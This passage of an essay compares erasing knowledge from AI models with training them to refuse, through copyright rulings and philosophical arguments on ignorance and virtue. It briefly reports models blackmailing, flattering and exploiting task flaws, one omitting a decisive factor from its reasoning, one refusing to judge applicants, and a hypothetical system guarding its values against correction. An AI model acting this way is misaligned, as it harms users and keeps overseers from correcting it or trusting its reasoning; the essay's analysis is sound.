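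On this reasoning, Stability AI had no copies to remove, but it still had to control what the model produced. Some pictures had included Getty's watermark, and the court held Stability AI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for a limited infringement of Getty's trade marks. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* also reports the judge's view that a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. If a court found that a model contained one, successfully removing it could therefore end that infringement, but making the system refuse requests for it could not. The judge allowed Getty to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the case that Getty was due to put to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

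On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters. Simple prompts had made OpenAI's models reproduce song lyrics. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that it did not matter exactly how the models memorised them. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court held that both the memorised and the displayed lyrics were reproductions. An EU exception for text and data mining covered the copies made while preparing the training data but not memorisation. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026).

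The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the English judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs, whereas GEMA could show that OpenAI's model reproduced lyrics. They would still lead developers to take different precautions. Under the German ruling, a filter that blocks the lyrics prevents new infringing answers but leaves the infringing copy in the weights. The court accepted that removing training data from a finished model is difficult. In *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, Bird & Bird therefore expects developers to combine output filters with licences or retraining.

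The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Conventus Law reports that GEMA entered lyrics, titles and style tags, repeating each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and that the resulting songs reproduced melodies the prompts did not contain. Suno argued that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA claimed only six works had been memorised, and that a copy may lose detail, as an MP3 does. It also held that offering the model to the public infringed copyright, even before anyone retrieved a song.

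Refusal could still help a developer under that last finding, which applies only if the model has memorised the works and they appear in response to open-ended prompts. A reliable filter could prevent the works from appearing, but Suno would still be liable for the copies in the model. The judgment is not final, and it would not help an illustrator whose style a model has learned without memorising any particular picture. Gandikota and colleagues saw no direct copies of specific artworks in their tests of Stable Diffusion.

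A decision from the EU's highest court may take longer. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice in November not to answer a Hungarian court's questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His views on training are provisional.

US law may put more weight on a model's outputs. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.) If they are right, suppression might be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own computers, even if the information survives in the weights. It would be less useful to a company that publishes the weights, since users could undo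 it.

In a pre-publication report of May 2025, which does not bind courts, the US Copyright Office said there is a strong argument that copying a model's weights can infringe copyright when the model has memorised protected material. It also said that effective limits on outputs can help a developer claim fair use, the US defence for some unlicensed copying. This gives developers a legal reason to install refusals and filters. The Office accepted that copyright does not cover style, but warned that imitations can still harm the market for an artist's work, which may count against fair use.

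### Parody, licensed work and the detection of copying

Legitimate users would lose more from erasure than from refusal, because a company can make exceptions to a refusal. An illustrator might want to draft new pages in their own style, or license that style to a publisher. A company could verify the illustrator and lift the refusal for that account, as Anthropic does for security researchers. If the company had erased the style instead, it would have to keep an unedited copy of the model for such customers, and people who downloaded the edited weights would have no authorised way to get the style back.

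Parody is harder for both approaches. EU law lets member states permit the use of protected works for caricature, parody or pastiche, and US courts often treat parody as fair use. Whether a picture is a parody depends on what it expresses about the original, and a rule triggered by a name does not take that into account. A system that can represent the style could at least assess the whole request, although it might judge wrongly. The effect on art history teaching depends on whose styles the developer removes. A rule about living artists would still let a teacher generate the same street in the styles of Rembrandt and Caravaggio, but it would considerably limit a teacher of contemporary illustration.

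A platform might find copies of a particular painting by comparing images, but to detect that a new picture imitates an illustrator, it needs a system that can recognise the illustrator's style. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test of erasure that also relied on recognising styles, in which GPT-5 tried to identify the artist from the edited model's pictures. If the same styles had been removed from GPT-5, it would have failed to identify them whether or not the erasure had worked.

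When the generator and the detector are separate systems, removing a style from the generator does not affect the detector. Gandikota and colleagues edited only the part of Stable Diffusion that produces the image. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded deep in the same model that reads text and pictures. Removing Miyazaki's style from such a model might also leave it unable to discuss his films or to tell an illustrator that a draft looks too much like one of them.

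## Innocence, self-restraint and virtue: the philosophical arguments

An image generator won't imitate a living illustrator's style if it has lost the style, or if it recognises the style and refuses. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people, whether it is better never to learn of some wrong or to know of it and refrain. They had in mind beings who feel temptation, earn praise and have some say in what they learn. That may not describe a language model, so some of their arguments apply to it better than others.

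### Choosing not to know

A juror who never hears about a defendant's earlier convictions cannot hold them against the defendant. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call this deliberate ignorance, the choice not to seek or use information. In the Max Planck Society interview *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, they argue that people should sometimes learn to do without information, and that rules should sometimes require them to. Hertwig adds that this idea contradicts a deep-rooted belief that humans are always curious.

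Ignorance is an attractive route to impartiality because it does not depend on anyone's character. A juror may be unable to overcome an unconscious prejudice by trying, but a court can keep the prejudicial fact out of the trial. The same argument applies to any decision-maker, human or not, that a fact would sway in the wrong direction and that cannot reliably set the fact aside. The models that favoured some job candidates despite anti-bias instructions fit this description.

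But the argument only supports keeping a particular fact from a particular decision-maker for a while. Jurors still know what a conviction is, and the judge can look up the defendant's record before sentencing. Jurors with no concept of a criminal record would be no fairer, and they would struggle to follow the trial of a prisoner accused of attacking a guard.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, argues more broadly that true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The general idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a well-prepared engineer could work out the details. Filtering a model's training data suits data hazards better than idea hazards, because removing every idea that could help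 someone cause harm would mean removing much of ordinary biology.

Some of the hazards arise from the learner's own weaknesses. A vivid description of a fine wine can harm a recovering alcoholic, and bad role models can corrupt even people who recognize them as bad. Alex Turner's concern that stories about deceptive AI make models more deceptive resembles the hazard of bad role models.

Ignorance can also make a promise believable. Bostrom describes two drivers who speed towards each other in a contest where the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot reliably swerve at the last moment, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a company's promise never to reveal how to make a toxin is more credible if its model does not contain the method, because then no thief or dishonest employee can extract it. But the blindfolded driver also cannot swerve to avoid a child in the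 road, and the model may be unable to help a doctor whose patient has swallowed the toxin.

These examples show that ignorance can be reasonable, but not that it is reasonable in any particular case. Bostrom deliberately leaves aside how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. In a footnote, he adds that people can become wiser by knowing something about "the dark side", and that too much fear of bad influences is stultifying.

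### What the veil of ignorance hides

Zhang and colleagues put John Rawls's principles of justice in their prompts. Rawls derived these principles from an imagined choice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or place in it. Somebody who might turn out to be poor has a reason to care how the rules treat the poor. Bostrom describes the reverse effect, in which rich people might stop supporting a welfare system if they were certain that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it.

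Rawls's veil of ignorance hides from the people choosing society's rules their own positions in it, but leaves them general knowledge of economics, psychology and how societies work. They need this knowledge because people who had never heard of racial discrimination could not choose a rule against it. The veil is therefore a good analogy for removing the name from a CV, or for neutralising the direction that represents sex in a language model's activations while it reads the CV, but it does not support training a model that never learns what sex is.

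Even the narrower use of the veil goes further than Rawls did. In the book, the veil lifts in stages, and the judges and administrators who apply the rules to particular cases know all the facts. Choosing whom to interview is a decision about particular cases, so the argument for hiding an applicant's sex has to come from evidence that recruiters or models misuse it, as Hertwig and Engel's approach would suggest. The motive also differs, because Rawls hides people's positions to stop them favouring themselves, and a screening model is not one of the applicants. A closer parallel would be a model choosing between its own draft and a person's without knowing which is which.

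### Milton on untested virtue

In 1643 the English Parliament ordered printers to obtain official approval for books before publishing them. The poet Milton attacked the order the following year in *Areopagitica*, writing, "I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue". He argued that God gave Adam reason and set temptation in front of him because obedience without choice deserves no praise, and that an Adam who could not have sinned would have been a puppet. He also argued that a censor who removed every occasion for sin would remove just as much virtue, because sin and virtue are different responses to the same things.

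This argument from merit does not apply to a screening model, because the model doesn't need to deserve praise. Milton's more practical objections apply better. He argues that a covetous man who loses all his treasure is still covetous, and a model trained on less abuse can likewise still tend to produce it. Bad books also help a careful reader "to discover, to confute, to forewarn", which is what a monitor has to do. Finally, censors have to read the books they ban, and Milton asks why anyone should trust them to be incorruptible if the books are so corrupting. A developer's filter likewise needs a classifier that can recognise the forbidden material.

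Milton also compares censorship to trying to pen in crows by shutting a park gate, since people learn bad behaviour in a thousand ways besides reading. This objection is weaker against filtering training data, because a developer controls almost everything a model reads in training, which no censor or parent can do for a person. Filtering fails only later, when users supply documents or retrain the model.

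Milton's weighing of harms against benefits is the part of the pamphlet that applies least well to AI. He believes that God values the growth of one virtuous person above the restraint of ten vicious ones. That may be a reasonable view of books that mostly endanger their readers' morals, but it is a bad rule for the biology of dangerous viruses, because one of the ten could kill thousands of people who never chose to read the book.

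### Wrongs without a name

In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor's repeated unwanted sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not make the official understand why she had left. She said her reasons were personal, and the claim failed. She and other women decided to hold a public meeting about such behaviour. They needed a name for it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

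The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this the main example of hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes Fricker's wider subject as wrongs done to people specifically as knowers. In *Children and Marginalization*, Bartlett (2022) discusses child victims of abuse and explains that society lacks the concept because it has marginalised the victims, who can then think about what happened only "inchoately at best". Adults who protect a child's innocence by keeping them from learning about abuse may also leave the child unable to report it.

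Later philosophers have pointed out that victims sometimes have the concept while the people with power over them lack it or refuse to use it. This variant fits AI better, because a model is usually in the official's position rather than Wood's. Suppose an employee tells a company's complaints chatbot about months of comments and touching without using the word "harassment". A model with the concept can name the problem and explain how to report it, while a model without it might file the complaint as a personality clash. That failure harms the employee, so Fricker's argument applies whether or not anyone can wrong a model.

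Charles Mills studied ignorance that benefits the people who have it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 22* summarises "white ignorance" as white people's shared and active ignorance about people of colour and race relations, caused partly by race itself. In *Global White Ignorance*, Mills writes that the present form of this ignorance either denies that white people have an advantage or attributes the advantage to their greater effort. It persists partly because accepted discourse excludes the categories that nonwhite people use to describe their situation. Toxicity filters that delete harmless writing by and about minorities could have a similar effect on a model, even if nobody intends it.

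McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, objects that Mills treats white people's outlook as too uniform, which obscures what poor people of different races have in common. That is a reasonable criticism of Mills's account of who is ignorant, but the question of whom the ignorance serves remains. Unlike an orchestra jury, which gives up some of its power to choose when a screen hides the players, an employer who keeps no record of applicants' race gives up nothing and can sincerely report having seen no sign of discrimination.

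### Self-control and temperance

The philosophers so far mostly compare knowing with not knowing, but Aristotle compared two people who both know. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug, 2022) gives a modern example in which one person strongly wants a piece of chocolate but resists, and another does not want it at all. Aristotle would call the first person self-controlled and the second temperate. He considered temperance better, although it takes less effort. He applied the distinction only to bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex, but many later philosophers have extended it to other virtues.

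McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that virtue differs in kind from self-restraint. For a truly courageous soldier, the duty to stay at a post silences the danger rather than outweighing it. The soldier sees the danger and still values staying alive, but does not regard the danger, here and now, as any reason to leave. If duty only outweighed the danger, the danger would still count for something, and we would naturally picture the soldier feeling some inclination to run. Courage would then be no more than successful self-control. A soldier who has to fight the urge to run does not see the situation in quite the same way as the courageous soldier, because desire has clouded the view.

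On this account, virtue is a reliable sensitivity to what each situation requires, and McDowell doubts that any set of rules can capture it. A kind person usually avoids upsetting others, but has to notice when the important fact is that somebody else has a right. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats the guidance people give to AI agents as a body of reasons that other considerations can weaken, strengthen or defeat, rather than as a closed set of rules.

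Many philosophers reject silencing. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, argues that acting virtuously can involve loss and that a wise person recognises this. A soldier who dies at their post has lost something, even if staying was right. Haug agrees that silencing is the wrong ideal for humans, but argues that its critics can then no longer sharply distinguish virtue from self-control, because someone who sees and regrets the loss will probably feel some pull towards avoiding it. *The continence of virtue* also treats the difference as one of degree, and describes virtue as self-control that has matured through practice and habit.

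The objection about loss has little force in hiring, because an employer loses nothing of value by giving an engineer's sex no weight. It matters more for hazardous biology. Refusing a real vaccine researcher sacrifices something of value even when the refusal is correct, and a system that gave the researcher's need no weight would have no reason to suggest a safer way to get the information.

Critics also say that silencing would suit only a god or some other being without feelings and appetites. If so, it might be a better ideal for a hiring program than for a human. But a language model may contain something that inclines it to act against its instructions. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, cites research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which altering the model's representations of emotions changed how often it used blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in its tasks.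 Zare stresses that this is not evidence that the model feels anything.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought that even a correct moral principle can be out of place in a decision. *Integration and Authority* (Smyth, 2018) retells a case Williams discussed, in which a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. The philosopher Charles Fried had thought it absurd to make the man toss a coin, but still looked for a principle that would permit him to choose her. Williams replied that if the man's motive includes the principle as well as the fact that she is his wife, he has "one thought too many".

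Smyth finds two mistakes in Williams's argument. Williams concentrates on what the man thinks during the rescue, although most moral theories allow people to act from trained habit. He also seems to reject any attempt to justify the man's choice, but it is reasonable to ask what makes him a good husband. These corrections leave room for a principle that people use to shape or examine their habits but don't think about each time they act.

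Williams was defending a man's partiality towards his wife, whereas hiring calls for impartiality, so only the structure of his argument applies here. Suppose a model reads a CV and reasons, "The candidate is a woman, and I must not let that count." It is following the right rule, but her sex has become part of its deliberation. The employer would prefer it to consider only her experience with networks. The extra thought can also do harm, as when GPT-5.6 Luna declined to judge far more people after being told to ignore their descriptions. The designers who train the model and the auditors who check it should be the ones thinking about whether sex counts. But the auditors cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to show whether it considered her sex, because a model can leave out a consideration that affected its decision, as Claude 4 Sonnet did with the CVs.

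### Knowing an applicant's sex and giving it no weight

McDowell's account suggests a third option besides erasing a concept and restraining its use. The model has the concept, recognises when it applies, and gives it no weight in decisions where it is irrelevant. A simple formula separates the three. Let *q* be the score an applicant deserves, and let *s* be 1 if the model recognises a woman and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the pull that this recognition exerts on the score, and *r* the correction that training or instructions apply:

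score = *q* + (*p* − *r*) × *s*

Erasure removes *s*. Self-restraint leaves the pull *p* in place and is meant to make *r* equal to it. Silencing sets *p* to zero for this decision, so there is nothing to correct. All three can give every applicant the right score.

The restrained, erased and silenced models behave differently when conditions change. Suppose the pull in favour of women and the correction against it are both 5 points. If a description of the company's culture raises the pull to 12 and the correction stays the same, the restrained model gives women 7 extra points. The erased and silenced models still give none, provided the description does not create a new pull. The restrained and silenced models also keep the concept for tasks that need it, such as checking job adverts.

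Switching Karvonen and Marks's edit on for CVs and off for adverts would give a similar result in a different way. While the edit is on, the model is more like a juror who has not heard about the convictions than a soldier who sees the danger. Somebody else also has to decide when sex is relevant and operate the switch, whereas McDowell's virtuous person makes that judgement without help.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes an artificial agent that makes some such judgements itself. The agent learns by trial and reward, but a component called a shield first removes any action that the morally relevant facts of the situation rule out. A "moral judge" tells the agent when it has violated an obligation. Removing an option before the agent compares the rest resembles silencing. The shield would not be enough for hiring, because rejecting an applicant is a permissible action, and a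 filter on actions alone cannot detect when she is wrongly rejected because she is a woman.

An employer could test a model for the third option in two ways. Swapping the name on a CV should leave the interview decision unchanged, and changing a person's sex in a question about military conscription should change the answer when the law treats men and women differently. The employer would need to repeat the first test with many company descriptions and job adverts, because a bias and the correction for it may cancel out in one setting but not in another.

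### Reliability without credit

Constantinescu and Crisp argue that robots cannot be virtuous because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. Zare, who cites them, thinks an artificial system could in principle have a character, but it would need internal states with real stakes for itself, a continuous history, and a model of itself that ties that history to lasting values.

This dispute doesn't matter to an applicant, who wants equal treatment whether or not the model deserves credit for it. If only reliability matters, it is better for the model to have no temptation, because then it has nothing to hold back when conditions change. Lacking the concept altogether can be more reliable still, if the task never needs the concept and nobody can restore it.

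Milton's demand for trial still makes sense as a demand for evidence. If a model faces 300 separate temptations and resists them all, a tester can be fairly confident that it gives in less than about 1% of the time. A model that gave in 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This estimate applies only to temptations like those in the test. Zare therefore asks for evidence that a disposition persists through interference, unfamiliar situations and changed incentives, and does not accept approved answers alone. A model that has never faced a temptation provides no such evidence, so its developer has to rely on keeping the temptation away.

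*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) claims a further advantage for temperance. A superintelligent system could rewrite its own code and remove any barriers its developers had built, but a temperate one would not want to, because temperance would be part of its character. But the same reasoning applies to bad characters. A system whose values were slightly wrong might protect them just as firmly, which would make it harder to correct than a system that merely followed rules. Temperance also gives no protection against people who have a copy of the weights, because they can retrain the system regardless of what it wants.

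### Who chose the ignorance

Bostrom recalls that his father sometimes missed a football match because of work and avoided the news until he could watch the repeat. The father chose his ignorance, knew what he was missing and could end it at any time. A model trained on filtered data could not have been asked for its consent, because it did not exist before training. A developer could ask a trained model whether it agrees to unlearn something, but agreement would be weak evidence of consent because the developer also trained it to give the answer. It is uncertain whether models have interests that consent would protect, but applicants, patients and users certainly do, and a developer can at least tell them what it has removed.

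A system can correct its own ignorance only if it detects that something is missing. A recruiter who reads a CV with the name blacked out can see the gap and ask about it. Wood and her colleagues recognised an experience they had no word for, and named it. A model without the concept of harassment may treat an account of it as a series of ordinary remarks, because people often describe harassment in familiar words. A user could explain the concept in a prompt, but the model would lose the explanation after the conversation unless someone saved it or retrained the model. Lasting correction therefore depends on the developer, who needs a record of the removed concepts and a way for users to report the results.

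The developer cannot use the model's ignorance as an excuse. Criminal law often treats people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, such as a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to look, much like people who know it. A developer that erases a concept has even less claim to ignorance, because it knows what it removed and can foresee some of the consequences. A developer that leaves the knowledge in and relies on the model's restraint is also responsible for foreseeable failures of that restraint.
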